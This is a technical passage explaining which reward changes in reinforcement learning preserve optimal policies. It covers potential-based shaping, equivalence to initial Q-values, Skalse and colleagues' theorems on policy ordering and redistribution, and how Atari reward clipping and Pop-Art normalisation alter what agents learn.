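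When several agents learn together, giving a final state a nonzero potential can also create a new equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. Grześ considers a two-step game in which two agents can reach final states worth 10, 9 or −10. No equilibrium of the original game leads to the −10 state, but one does if the developer gives that state a large enough potential.

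### How much shaping speeds up learning

Preserving the optimal policy does not determine how quickly the agent finds it. Ng, Harada and Russell tested learning speed in a square grid where the agent has to get from one corner to the opposite one. The agent loses 1 point per move, and there is no discounting. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise.

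They reasoned that a move towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress on average, so the agent should need about d/0.8 moves from a square d steps away. They used −d/0.8 as the potential. On a 10×10 grid, this potential rises from −22.5 at the start to 0 at the goal. A step closer earns 1.25 − 1 = 0.25 points, and a step further away loses 2.25. Without shaping, either step loses 1 point, and the agent can tell which is better only by working backwards from the goal.

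Away from the edges, trying to move towards the goal yields an average of 0.8 × 1.25 − 1 = 0 points per step. We would expect this of a good potential, because if Φ equals the optimal expected return from every state, the optimal return in the shaped task is 0 everywhere. An agent that starts with all its estimates at 0 then already has the correct state values. The experiments also included half of the distance-based potential, which gives the same guidance at half the strength.

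In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The simpler potential was −((5 − n − 0.5)/5)t, where n is the number of subgoals the agent has reached and t is a rough estimate of the steps it needs to reach the goal directly. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. The agent can't earn this increase twice by returning to a flag, because the state includes a record of which flags it has collected. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports that potentials based on distances and subgoals substantially reduced learning time, but both tasks were small grids whose designers could estimate the optimal returns quite well.

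Wiewiora's proof that shaping is equivalent to different starting Q-values explains how shaping speeds up learning. In the proof, one Q-learning agent receives the shaping rewards and starts with Q-values Q₀(s, a), while another receives no shaping rewards but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If both agents have the same experiences, they make the same updates to their Q-values.

Both agents ride from East to North on the circular track, with a learning rate of 0.5. The agent with shaping starts with all Q-values at 0. Its error is 3.2 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 3.2, so its value at East rises to 1.6. The agent without shaping starts with Q-values of 4 at East and 8 at North. Its error is 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2, so its value at East rises to 5.6. The two values at East still differ by 4, and by induction they do so after every later update.

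The two agents also act alike if their choice of action depends only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. This holds for an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, for one that occasionally takes a random action, and for one that uses a softmax. Wiewiora concludes that in tasks with a limited number of discrete states, developers might as well set the starting values instead of shaping the rewards. The result extends to Sarsa, the family of algorithms that Randløv and Alstrøm used. For continuous states, Wiewiora leaves open whether shaping has advantages over setting the starting values. A neural network doesn't store a separate value for each state that a developer could set in advance.

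In this setting, shaping amounts to giving the agent a starting point, and a misleading potential gives it a bad one. Parr warns that a terrible choice of potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but adds that the damage is limited because the optimal policy remains unchanged. Even so, if training ends before the agent finds the optimal policy, a bad potential can leave it with a worse policy than it would have learned without shaping.

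The head start can disappear completely. R-max is an algorithm that builds a model of its environment and solves the model before acting, assuming that places it hasn't explored enough are as good as possible. Grześ shows that potentials in places it already knows have no effect on its behaviour, however informative they are. Potentials in unknown places do affect it, because those places are end states in the model. These potentials only have to be non-negative to keep the algorithm optimistic, whereas earlier work required every potential to be at least as high as the true optimal return. Grześ traces the stricter requirement to a term included by mistake in the earlier work's formula.

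*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares shaping methods on a simulated humanoid robot, which is far more complicated than a grid. Direct shaping adds the current value of Φ to the reward at every step, where Φ might measure how upright the robot is, while potential-based shaping rewards improvements in Φ. The potential-based version learned only slightly faster, but its results depended much less on the size of the shaping rewards, which makes them easier to tune. The theorem helps explain this, because multiplying a potential by 10 gives another potential and so leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whereas multiplying a direct reward by 10 may make standing upright more valuable than moving.

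### Potentials that change during training

Taylor, Harutyunyan and Bowling point out that the need for a well-defined potential function limits the method. When developers don't have a good one in advance, they may want the program to learn it during training. But if the potential changes during training, the cancellation can fail in a new way. Suppose the potential at North is 8 when the bicycle arrives, and the program lowers it to 5 before the bicycle leaves. If the program then subtracts 5 instead of 8, the bicycle keeps 3 extra points.

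Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that the guarantee still holds if the program stores a state's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts that same number when the agent leaves, even if Φ has changed since. The sum then reduces to minus the potential of the starting state at the start of the episode, which no action can affect. Grześ's rule about final states applies here too. Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds in general, because a fixed set of starting Q-values can't account for later changes in the potential.

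Many agents receive an exploration bonus for novelty, for example when they reach a screen that they have rarely seen or cannot predict well. These bonuses are harder to fit into this form because they depend on everything the agent has seen so far. They may also lead the agent to seek novelty instead of points. Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) converts them into a form that preserves the optimal policy. In its basic version, the agent receives its bonuses as usual, and the program subtracts their total, adjusted for discounting, on the last step.

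For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent earns bonuses of 3, 2 and 1 on its first three steps. Their discounted sum is 3 + 1.8 + 0.81 = 5.61. If the episode ends on the fourth step, the program subtracts 5.61/0.9³, about 7.7, from that step's reward. With this subtraction, the discounted bonuses add up to 0 for every trajectory, so they can't change the optimal policy.

This conversion assumes that episodes end and that the program can make the correction when they do. In long episodes, discounting makes the correction very large. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 1,000-step episode requires a deduction of about 23,000 on the last step. An agent with limited memory would also find the deduction hard to predict.

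Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS) lets the total bonus depend on the agent's actions, so the bonuses don't have to cancel. It corrects bonuses that would make a worse action outrank the best one. Its developers report better results with it than with methods that force the bonuses to cancel on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which scoring any points takes a long series of correct moves.

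ADOPS uses the agent's own estimates of future points and future bonuses to decide which bonuses to correct, so its guarantee depends on those estimates being accurate. They are least accurate early in training, when the agent relies most on its exploration bonuses. An agent that has never scored in *Montezuma's Revenge* has no evidence about which actions lead to points, so it can't yet tell which bonuses need correcting.

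## Every change that keeps the optimum when the environment is known

Positive scaling and potential-based shaping preserve the optimal policy in every environment, so they suit a developer who knows nothing about the game. A developer who knows the game's transition probabilities and discount factor can safely make many more changes, and Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which ones in a 2023 paper. They were studying reward learning, in which a program infers a reward function from human demonstrations or comparisons. Such data usually fits many reward functions equally well, so they asked which differences between those functions affect the agent's behaviour.

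### A test for a single environment

Skalse and colleagues call a change of reward optimality-preserving if there is a function Ψ, which assigns a number to every state, such that for every state and action

average of [new reward + γΨ(next state)] ≤ Ψ(state)

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under the old reward. The average runs over the states the action might lead to. According to their Theorem 3.2, the changes that pass this test are all the changes that keep the set of optimal policies in that environment.

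The proof starts from the fact that every state has at least one optimal action, so Ψ(state) must equal the largest value of the left-hand side in that state. This is the Bellman equation for the new reward, and with γ below 1 it has only one solution. Ψ is therefore the optimal value of each state under the new reward, and the actions that reach equality are the new optimal actions. The test requires these to be the old optimal actions too. Conversely, if two rewards have the same optimal actions, the optimal values under the new reward can serve as Ψ.

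Suppose an agent presses one of a machine's three buttons at every step, forever. There is only one state, and γ = 0.9. A developer changes the buttons' rewards from 1, 0.5 and 0 to 5, 1 and 4.9. The new rewards pass the test with Ψ = 50.

| Button | Old reward | Old return if always pressed | New reward | New return if always pressed | New reward + 0.9 × 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 10 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
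| Green | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 46 |
| Blue | 0 | 0 | 4.9 | 49 | 49.9 |

Red is still the best button, but green and blue have swapped ranks. This makes no difference to an agent that learns to press red, but it matters if the agent's network underestimates red or training ends too soon. Under the old reward, such an agent would settle for green, with a return of 5. Under the new reward, it would settle for blue, which earns 98% of the highest possible return under the new reward but 0 under the old one.

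Even an agent close to the optimum can move away from it. Pressing red 90% of the time and green 10% has an old return of 9.5 and a new return of 46. Always pressing blue has a new return of 49, so a learning algorithm that compared these two policies by new return would choose blue.

The firing bonus in the submarine game passes the test in still water. Ψ can be 72.9, 81, 90 and 100 at the four depths and 0 after the end. Diving then gives equality at every depth, and firing never gives more than 35, which is below Ψ at every depth. In the current, where each dive succeeds with probability 0.7, the best first action is surfacing for 30 points, so Ψ at the start would have to be 30. Firing earns 35 with the bonus, which is more than 30, so no Ψ passes.

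The test also requires tied actions to stay tied, so a change that only breaks a tie between two optimal actions fails. Such a change is harmless, since every policy that is optimal afterwards was optimal before. Setting all rewards to 0 also fails, but with better reason, since it would make blue optimal as well as red.

If a developer only cares how an optimal agent acts from the start state, more changes are acceptable. Skalse and colleagues show that the best actions may change in states that optimal policies never visit, as long as entering those states doesn't become worthwhile. In the grid world, for example, changing the step reward from −0.04 to −0.045 changed the best action in square (3,1), which optimal policies never visit.

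### Comparing rewards in a standard form

Converting two rewards to a normal form makes it easier to see what they have in common. *MDP Geometry, Normalization and Reward Balancing Solvers* (2024) describes a kind of potential-based shaping that brings the optimal value of every state to 0, and calls the resulting reward normal. According to *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each family of rewards connected by such shaping contains exactly one normal form. In this form, all rewards are 0 or negative, and at least one action in each state has a reward of 0.

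For the three buttons, the old rewards become 0, −0.5 and −1, and the new ones become 0, −4 and −0.1. Each number is the return the agent loses if it presses that button once and then plays optimally. Two rewards have the same optimal policies if their normal forms have zeros in the same places, as these do. But the policy ordering changes, because preserving it would require the normal forms to be proportional.

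### The full policy ordering

Skalse and colleagues left it to future work to determine which changes preserve the policy ordering. Skalse and Abate did so in their paper on misspecification. Assuming that the agent can reach every state, they showed that two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when one can be turned into the other by positive scaling, potential-based shaping and successor redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

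In the proof, a policy's expected return is a sum over all states and actions. Each term multiplies the average reward for taking an action in a state by the discounted number of times the policy does so, so the return is linear in these counts. With three buttons, we can draw every policy as a point in a triangle whose corners are "always red", "always green" and "always blue". Policies with equal returns lie on parallel lines. Two rewards order all the policies the same way only if their lines are parallel and their returns increase in the same direction, which means that one set of returns is a positive affine transformation of the other.

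Under the old rewards, tossing a coin between red and blue is exactly as good as pressing green. Any reward that preserves the ordering must keep this tie, so green's reward has to be halfway between the other two. Rewards of 5, 2.5 and 0 for red, green and blue preserve the ordering, but 5, 1 and 0 do not, even though they rank the buttons correctly. A policy that presses red 40% of the time and blue 60% used to have a return of 4, less than green's 5. With the second set of rewards, it has a return of 20, and green has 10.

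Preserving the ordering is therefore a much stricter requirement. A never-ending game with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 average rewards, one for each action in each state. A developer who wants to keep the ordering can choose only 101 numbers, which are 100 potentials and one scaling factor. If each state has a single best action, a developer who only wants to keep the optimal policies can vary all 400 rewards, within limits.

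### Moving reward between the outcomes of an action

In the submarine's current, where a dive succeeds with probability 0.7, a developer could redistribute reward by adding 3 points for a successful dive and subtracting 7 for a failed one. The average change is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0, so every Q-value stays the same under every policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that the only reward changes that leave the Q-values unchanged are those that average to zero in this way for every state and action.

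This works only while the probabilities stay the same. Suppose the developer adds 300 points for success and subtracts 700 for failure, which still averages 0. If the current weakens and dives succeed with probability 0.8, each dive earns an extra 0.8 × 300 − 0.2 × 700 = 100 points on average, so diving becomes worthwhile even if the wreck is empty. With the signs reversed, each dive would lose 100 points on average, and the submarine would avoid diving.

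Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this example. Given any reward and two environments, we can redistribute the reward so that every action keeps its average reward in the first environment, while each action whose transition probabilities differ between the two has any average reward we choose in the second. For each such action, the rewards for its outcomes must satisfy two linear equations, one for the average in each environment. These equations always have a solution because the two sets of probabilities differ.

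In the extreme case, an outcome never occurs, and its reward can take any value without changing the optimal policy. No dive fails in still water, so a reward of a million points for failing would have no effect there. But in the current, an agent trained on that reward would dive because the dive might fail.

This is a problem for developers who learn a reward function in a simulator and then use it on a real robot. Two rewards that are equivalent in the simulator may lead to completely different behaviour outside it, and developers can't tell which one is right from any amount of simulator data if the data depends on the reward only through Q-values. But the theorem doesn't establish that a learned reward will usually be this bad. The closer the two environments are, the more extreme the rewards have to be to have this effect. If the success probability rises only from 0.7 to 0.71, gaining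 100 points per dive takes a bonus of 3,000 and a penalty of 7,000. The original bonus of 3 and penalty of 7 would change the average by only 0.1.

Skalse and Abate likewise expect rewards that are equivalent in one environment to lead to similar policies in a nearly identical one, but their first paper did not analyse this case. Its definitions treat two rewards as either equivalent or not. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) adds a definition based on the distance between reward functions, which distinguishes small errors from large ones.

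A developer can rule out redistribution by making the reward depend only on the state and action, so that an action's average reward doesn't depend on where the action leads. Other changes can still alter the optimal policy in a new environment. The firing bonus depends only on the state and action, but it changed the optimal policy when the current appeared.

Shaping can also change the optimal policy if its discount factor γ differs from the agent's, as happened with the bicycle that waited forever at North. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen in any environment where the agent's actions affect where it goes.

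### Certain outcomes and gambles

Many of the reward changes that developers use on Atari games are increasing functions, which give larger numbers to larger rewards. If an agent chooses once between certain outcomes, any increasing function preserves its choice, because the choice depends only on the order of the outcomes (ordinal information). A choice between gambles, such as the policy that mixed red and blue, also depends on how far apart the outcomes are (cardinal information).

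Adding up rewards over time also requires knowing their relative sizes, not just their order. With γ = 0.9, a single reward of 1.9 is worth as much as two successive rewards of 1, since 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Squaring the rewards makes the single one worth 3.61, while the pair is still worth 1.9. Skalse and colleagues use a game with these rewards to show that in some environments, multiplying the rewards of possible moves by a positive constant is the only change to them that preserves the ranking of all partial trajectories.

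Any increasing function that maps 0 to 0 preserves this ranking in some other environments, such as one where the agent has no choices and earns one positive reward followed by zeros. But such functions do not preserve the optimal policy in general, because compressing large rewards can make the agent prefer a safe payoff to a gamble with a higher average.

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's choices between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, the agent acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. This function is unique up to positive affine transformations, which means one can only multiply it by a positive constant and add a constant.

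The reason is that, for any three outcomes, the agent considers some gamble between the best and the worst exactly as good as the middle one. If that gamble gives the best outcome with probability 0.8, the middle outcome's utility must lie 80% of the way from the worst outcome's utility to the best's. Once we have chosen utilities for the best and worst outcomes, the agent's preferences determine all the others.

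Theorem 3.12 of Skalse and colleagues applies this result to trajectories, with the return as the utility. Apart from changes to rewards the agent can never reach, which can be arbitrary, a reward change preserves all choices between gambles over trajectories exactly when it combines positive scaling with potential-based shaping that gives every start state the same potential.

Shaping lowers each return by the potential of the starting state, because the shaping terms telescope. If all start states have the same potential, shaping therefore lowers every return by the same constant. Conversely, any reward change that lowers the return of every full trajectory by the same amount is potential shaping. If two full trajectories reach a state through the same opening moves and then continue differently, the reward change lowers their total returns equally and affects their shared opening moves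 equally, so it must also lower the returns of the two continuations equally. The amount by which it lowers the return from a reachable state onward thus depends only on that state, and this amount is the state's potential.

The condition on start states matters when we compare trajectories that begin in different places. Suppose one start state has a potential of 0 and another has a potential of 10. Shaping leaves a return of 8 from the first state unchanged but lowers a return of 12 from the second to 2, which reverses the preference between the two trajectories. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) contains a related proof that shaping preserves preferences between distributions of trajectories if and only if those distributions have the same distribution of start states.

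The policy ordering doesn't require the start states to have equal potentials, because an agent can't choose where it starts. If both start states are equally likely, shaping lowers the expected return of every policy by 5. Similarly, redistribution preserves the policy ordering because the agent can choose to dive but can't choose whether the dive succeeds. Adding 3 points to one trajectory and subtracting 7 from another may still reverse the order of individual trajectories, such as a lucky dive and an unlucky one.

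When rewards are learned from human judgements, comparisons with errors can contain more information than perfect ones. Suppose a person watches two clips of an agent and picks the better one. A person who never makes mistakes always picks the clip with the higher return, whether it is ahead by 1 point or by 2, so these choices give only ordinal information. In a common model of human error, people make more mistakes when the returns are closer. With the model's noise parameter set to 1, they pick the better clip 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 88% if it is 2, so the size of the gap, which is cardinal information, can be inferred from the error rate. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the errors having exactly this form and on unlimited data.

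### Why the 1999 theorem still holds

These results are consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's finding that only positive scaling and potential-based shaping are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. Their guarantee has to hold for every environment and every original reward, while Theorem 3.2 starts from one environment and one original reward. For example, the button rewards of 5, 1 and 4.9 preserve the optimal policy of an agent whose original rewards were 1, 0.5 and 0. This change adds 4, 0.5 and 4.9 to the rewards for the three buttons. If all three original rewards had been 1, the same additions would make blue the only optimal choice.

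| What must stay the same | Where | Permitted changes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policies | One environment, one original reward | Any change that passes the Ψ test |
| Policy ordering | One environment | Positive scaling, shaping, redistribution |
| Choices between gambles over trajectories | One environment | Positive scaling, shaping with equal potentials at all start states, any change to unreachable rewards |
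| Optimal policies | Every environment, every original reward | Positive scaling, shaping |

A change can preserve the policy ordering for every set of transition probabilities without being a combination of scaling and shaping, as an example from Skalse and Abate shows. In one state, a certain action earns 1 point if the agent stays there and 0.5 if it moves to a second state. Nothing else earns any points. The change swaps these two numbers. Whatever the probabilities, the action earns between 0.5 and 1 on average both before and after the swap, so the best policies are always those that take it most often, with earlier uses counting for more. The ordering is therefore the same in every environment, but no combination of scaling and shaping turns one reward into the other.

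This does not contradict the 1999 theorem either, because the original reward is fixed. The swap subtracts 0.5 points for staying and adds 0.5 for moving. Suppose that in another game the same action always moves the agent and earns nothing, while a second action leads to the same place and earns 0.1. The second action is better before the swap, but the added 0.5 points make the first one better.

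## Clipping Atari rewards to −1, 0 and +1

Clipping, the most widely used reward change in Atari research, is neither scaling nor shaping, so no general theorem guarantees that it preserves the optimal policy. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained the first version of DQN on seven games with the same network, algorithm and learning rate. During training, they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left rewards of 0 unchanged. They tested the agents on the unmodified games.

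*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) clipped rewards so that one learning rate could be used for all seven of its games, whose scores differ greatly in scale. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), the highest possible scores on Atari range from 10 in *Surround* to 89 million in *Video Pinball*. If no reward is larger than 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted return can't exceed 100 in any game.

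Mnih and colleagues also warned that clipping could affect the agent's performance because the agent "cannot differentiate between rewards of different magnitude". The better-known 2015 version of DQN, from *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, kept the clipping. It also clipped the agent's errors to the range from −1 to +1, which limits the size of an update but does not change the rewards.

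### The sign function and clipping to a range

Researchers use "clipping" for two functions. The 2013 paper describes the sign function, which replaces every positive number with 1 and every negative number with −1. The other function, range clipping, replaces numbers above 1 with 1 and numbers below −1 with −1, and leaves the rest unchanged. Both give the same result for whole numbers, so the choice doesn't matter for Atari games, which award whole points. But a reward of 0.2 becomes 1 under the sign function and stays 0.2 under range clipping.

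Range clipping and the sign function have different effects in the 4×3 grid world, where each step has a reward of −0.04 and the two exits have rewards of +1 and −1. Range clipping leaves these rewards unchanged, but the sign function changes the step reward to −1, the same as the bad exit. The best policy is then to take the short route past the bad exit, and the agent ends up in that exit in 19% of episodes instead of 1.4%. Its average score under the original rewards falls from 0.705 to 0.386.

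The two functions also differ if a program rescales the rewards first. Dividing the submarine game's points by 100 gives 0.2 for the fish, 0.3 for the buoy and 1 for the wreck. Range clipping leaves these values unchanged, but the sign function turns all three into 1.

### Counting rewards instead of adding up points

With whole-number rewards, the clipped return is the number of positive rewards minus the number of negative ones, with each reward discounted according to its delay. Hessel and colleagues write that if all nonzero rewards are larger than 1, the agent maximises the frequency of positive rewards instead of their sum.

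In the submarine game, clipping makes the fish, the buoy and the wreck each worth 1. With γ = 0.9, diving to the wreck has a clipped return of 0.729, while surfacing and firing each have a return of 1. An agent that learns the clipped task perfectly will surface or fire immediately, and its raw score will be 30 or 20 instead of 100.

*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen et al., 2018) gives the example of a bowling game with a single throw, where the reward is the number of pins the ball hits. After clipping, hitting one pin and hitting ten both earn 1, so a policy that always hits all ten is still optimal, but so is any policy that always hits at least one.

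If the throws are uncertain, clipping can make the best policy suboptimal. Suppose a hard throw hits all ten pins half the time and misses otherwise, while an easy throw always hits one. The hard throw averages 5 pins, but after clipping it is worth 0.5 on average and the easy throw is worth 1, so the agent chooses the easy throw.

In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and can sometimes eat the ghosts too. According to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez et al., 2016), a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points and a pellet is worth 25. If the agent has time to eat either one 1,600-point ghost or two pellets, the ghost gives more raw reward (1,600 against 50), but the pellets give more clipped reward (2 against 1). The pellet figure may be wrong, since the arcade original awarded 10 points, but clipping reverses this choice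 for any pellet worth less than 800.

In the real game, pellets stay in the maze, so an agent that chases a ghost can usually come back for them. Suppose 100 pellets lie ahead, one step apart. A detour to catch a ghost takes ten steps, and returning takes another nine. With γ = 0.99 and each pellet worth 25 points, the two routes compare as follows.

| Route | Raw score | Raw return | Number of rewards | Clipped return |
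|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pellets only | 2,500 | 1,585 | 100 | 63.4 |
| Ghost first, then pellets | 4,100 | 2,771 | 101 | 53.3 |

After clipping, catching the ghost still adds one reward, so it would be worthwhile without discounting. But with discounting, the detour delays 100 rewards of 1 to gain one more, so the agent ignores the ghost. Consistent with this, the agent that van Hasselt and colleagues trained with clipped rewards showed no preference for ghosts over pellets, whereas one they trained without clipping learned to hunt ghosts.

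### Large and small penalties

Clipping also turns every loss into −1, whatever its size. Suppose one route to a prize always loses 5 points, and another loses 1,000 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The average losses are 5 and 100 points, so the first route is better. After clipping, they are 1 and 0.1, so the second route appears better.

*Asterix* has an extreme penalty that its designers probably didn't intend. The score counter has only six digits and resets when it reaches a million. Schaul and colleagues point out that the agent receives this as a one-step reward of −1,000,000, and they say the ideal policy is to stop collecting points just before the reset. After clipping, the reward for the reset is −1, and the next item the agent collects gives +1. If there is enough time to collect a few more items, the best policy under clipped rewards is to continue through the reset,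 even though this loses almost the entire score.

Schaul and colleagues name *Bowling* and *Skiing* as games that clipping can make impossible to solve. *Skiing* gives a large negative reward at each step. Clipping turns each of these rewards into −1, so even a much larger penalty would count no more than an ordinary step.

### When clipping is harmless

Clipping preserves the ranking of policies if all nonzero rewards have the same size. If a game's only rewards are 50, 0 and −50, clipping divides them all by 50. Like any scaling, this can change the ranking if the agent also receives an entropy reward. In *Pong*, every reward is already 1, 0 or −1, so clipping changes nothing.

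Clipping rewards of different sizes is harmless if it leaves the same policies optimal. This happens, for instance, when, after discounting, one policy collects at least as many rewards of every size as any other policy and no more penalties of any size. That policy is optimal whether each reward counts for its full points or only for 1. *Breakout* comes close to this because a player who clears the whole screen collects the points for every brick, even though the upper rows are worth more. With discounting, clipping can still change the best order in which to hit the bricks.

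A developer can't tell from the list of rewards alone whether the second condition holds, because clipping can reverse a choice between any two positive whole-number rewards of different sizes. Suppose the submarine can either hit the fish for a guaranteed 20 points or try for the buoy, which is worth 30 points, with an 80% chance of success. Trying for the buoy is better because it earns 24 points on average, but after clipping it earns an average of 0.8 while the fish earns 1. If the rewards are a and b, with b larger, this reversal happens whenever the chance of getting b is between a/b and 1.

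Clipping can also change the optimal policy when a reward and a penalty differ in size. A gamble that wins 30 points with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 10 is worth 6 points on average, so it is better than doing nothing. After clipping, it is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so doing nothing is better. For games with whole-number rewards, clipping therefore preserves the optimal policy under all transition probabilities only if every nonzero reward has the same size.

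The effect of clipping can also depend on how long a step lasts. Atari agents usually repeat each action for four frames. If the program adds up the points from those frames before clipping, hitting two fish in one step earns the same reward as hitting one. Longer steps make this more likely. In *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2026), for example, the combined effect of two settings was that the agent repeated each action for 16 frames.

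### Why researchers clipped rewards anyway

Clipping let one agent learn many games without separate tuning. Using a different learning rate for each game would have left the rewards unchanged, but Mnih and colleagues wanted a single agent that needed no information about each game. The 2013 agents outperformed all previous approaches on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

Pohlen and colleagues criticise clipping for changing the optimal policies, but they also explain why it stabilises learning. DQN computes its learning targets partly from its own estimates. Training can diverge if these targets vary too much, and clipping the rewards reduces that variation.

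van Hasselt and colleagues measured how much clipping evens out the gradients, which determine the direction and size of the updates to the network. They took the typical gradient size in each of 57 games and looked at the range that covered 95% of the games. Without clipping, the largest sizes in this range were more than a million times the smallest. With clipping, the ratio was just under 10,000. That is still a wide range, but it makes it much easier to find one learning rate that works for most games.

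Dividing all of a game's rewards by the largest one would also keep them between −1 and +1, and it would preserve the policy ordering. But the developer would have to know the largest reward in advance, and small rewards would become tiny. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the reward for a 25-point pellet would shrink to about 0.016. An agent early in training eats far more pellets than ghosts, so it would learn mostly from these tiny rewards. With clipping, each pellet gives a reward of 1.

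Counting rewards is also a good strategy in many Atari games. Schaul and colleagues say this heuristic fits how designers built these games, and in their comparison of scaling methods, clipping produced a significantly higher mean score than the alternatives. In *Time Pilot*, for example, van Hasselt and colleagues found that an agent with clipped rewards shot at anything that moved and ignored the valuable mothership, yet scored more in the long run than an agent that targeted the mothership.

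Schaul and colleagues also built an agent with ten sets of value estimates, five for clipped rewards and five for raw rewards, each with a different discount factor. Before each episode, the agent chose the set most likely to produce a high raw score. When they balanced the sizes of the errors across the sets, this agent did much better than one with a single set, and they attribute a good part of the improvement to the clipped rewards. The agent could follow the clipped rewards in games where that raised the raw score and use the raw rewards in the others.

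This defence depends on how Atari designers award points. Van Hasselt and colleagues say the frequency of rewards is a good heuristic for Atari but does not generalise to other domains.

### Why the training curves can hide the problem

An agent trained on clipped rewards can improve at its training objective while its raw score falls. Suppose a *Ms. Pac-Man* agent eats 100 pellets and one 1,600-point ghost per game early in training, and 120 pellets but no ghosts later. Its total clipped reward per game rises from 101 to 120, but its raw score falls from 4,100 to 3,000. The training loss may also fall, because it measures how accurately the agent predicts clipped returns.

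In 2013, Mnih and colleagues found that the average total reward per game was so noisy on *Seaquest* and *Breakout* that the agent did not appear to improve steadily. They therefore also tracked the agent's predicted Q-values on a fixed set of screens. These predictions rose much more smoothly, but they are estimates of the clipped return. A rise in them suggests that the agent is finding rewards more often or sooner, but it doesn't show that the agent is scoring more points.

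The final raw score shows that an agent played poorly but not why. On *Seaquest*, DQN averaged 1,705 points and the human expert 28,010. On *Q\*bert*, the scores were 1,952 and 18,900. Mnih and colleagues explained that these games require long-term strategies. That is plausible, but an agent could also score poorly because it has learned to collect many small rewards instead of a few large ones. Reporting the clipped return alongside the raw score would help to distinguish these explanations. If a low-scoring agent has a higher clipped return than the human expert, the clipped objective is probably the problem. If its clipped return is also low, the agent did poorly even on the objective it was trained to maximize.

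Castro describes the effect of clipping as aliasing, because the agent can't tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000, even if they come from very different game states. Castro concludes that the rewards, like the states, are only partially observable. The screen still shows whether the agent has eaten a ghost or a pellet, but both earn a reward of 1. More training can't teach the agent that the ghost is worth more points, because the clipped rewards don't contain that information.

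Training on clipped rewards and reporting raw scores is still common. *ANO* (2026) trains on the sign of each reward and records raw scores for evaluation. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), the game returns unclipped rewards, but the program stores only their signs in the replay buffer, the memory of past steps from which the agent learns. A developer who looked only at the game's output might not realise that the agent learns from clipped rewards.

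*Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains populations of agents on the signs of the rewards but measures their fitness by the raw score of a full game. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, one of its four games, the best policy for the signs can differ from the best policy for the raw score.

*AtariBench* (2026) tests how well vision-language models, which process images and text, play Atari games. It compares them with specialised agents trained on clipped rewards and scores both by raw points. The specialised agents ranked first in 14 of 16 games.

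## Training on the unclipped score: Double DQN on 57 Atari games

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained agents on the points the games actually award to find out what clipping had changed. They used Double DQN, a variant of DQN that is less prone to overestimating Q-values. Without clipping, rewards would again differ hugely in scale between games, so they replaced clipping with Pop-Art, which normalises the learning targets without changing the rewards.

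### How Pop-Art works

A learning target is the number towards which the agent moves its value estimate, in this case the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Pop-Art keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of these targets and trains the network on

(target − μ)/σ

To get a value in game points, the program multiplies the network's output by σ and adds μ. On its own, this would cause trouble whenever μ and σ changed, because the values of all states would change too, including those the agent had already learned correctly. Pop-Art therefore adjusts the weights w and the bias b of the network's last layer at the same moment:

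new w = (σ/new σ) × w

new b = (σb + μ − new μ)/new σ

Suppose μ = 10, σ = 20 and the network outputs 0.5 for some state, which means 20 points. If μ then rises to 60 and σ to 80, the same output would mean 100 points. The adjustment changes the output to −0.5, and −0.5 × 80 + 60 is still 20.

The agent's objective remains the discounted sum of raw points. At any moment, σ and μ are the same for every state and action, so they can't change which action has the highest value. Subtracting a constant from every reward would favour short episodes, but subtracting μ doesn't, because the program adds μ back before it uses a value to compute the next target.

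The program updates μ and σ before it trains on a new target, which protects the network from sudden large rewards. At the update rate van Hasselt and colleagues used for μ and σ (0.0001), no normalised target can be further than 100 from zero. If all earlier targets were 0, the first reward produces a normalised target of about 100, whether it is worth 10 points or a million.

They tested the last-layer adjustment separately on a network that learned to read binary numbers up to 1,023, with 65,535 appearing once every thousand examples. Without the adjustment, each 65,535 disrupted the network's answers for the small numbers, and the errors were much higher than with it.

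### The 57-game comparison

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained three versions of Double DQN. One clipped rewards and errors as usual, one clipped neither, and one clipped neither but used Pop-Art. After 200 million frames of training, they took the best agent for each game and measured its raw score over 100 episodes of up to 30 minutes.

They first compared gradient sizes across games. With Pop-Art, typical sizes in 95% of the games lay between roughly 1 and 20, while with clipping they varied by a factor of almost 10,000. Pop-Art therefore made gradient sizes more even across games than clipping did, without discarding the size of the rewards.

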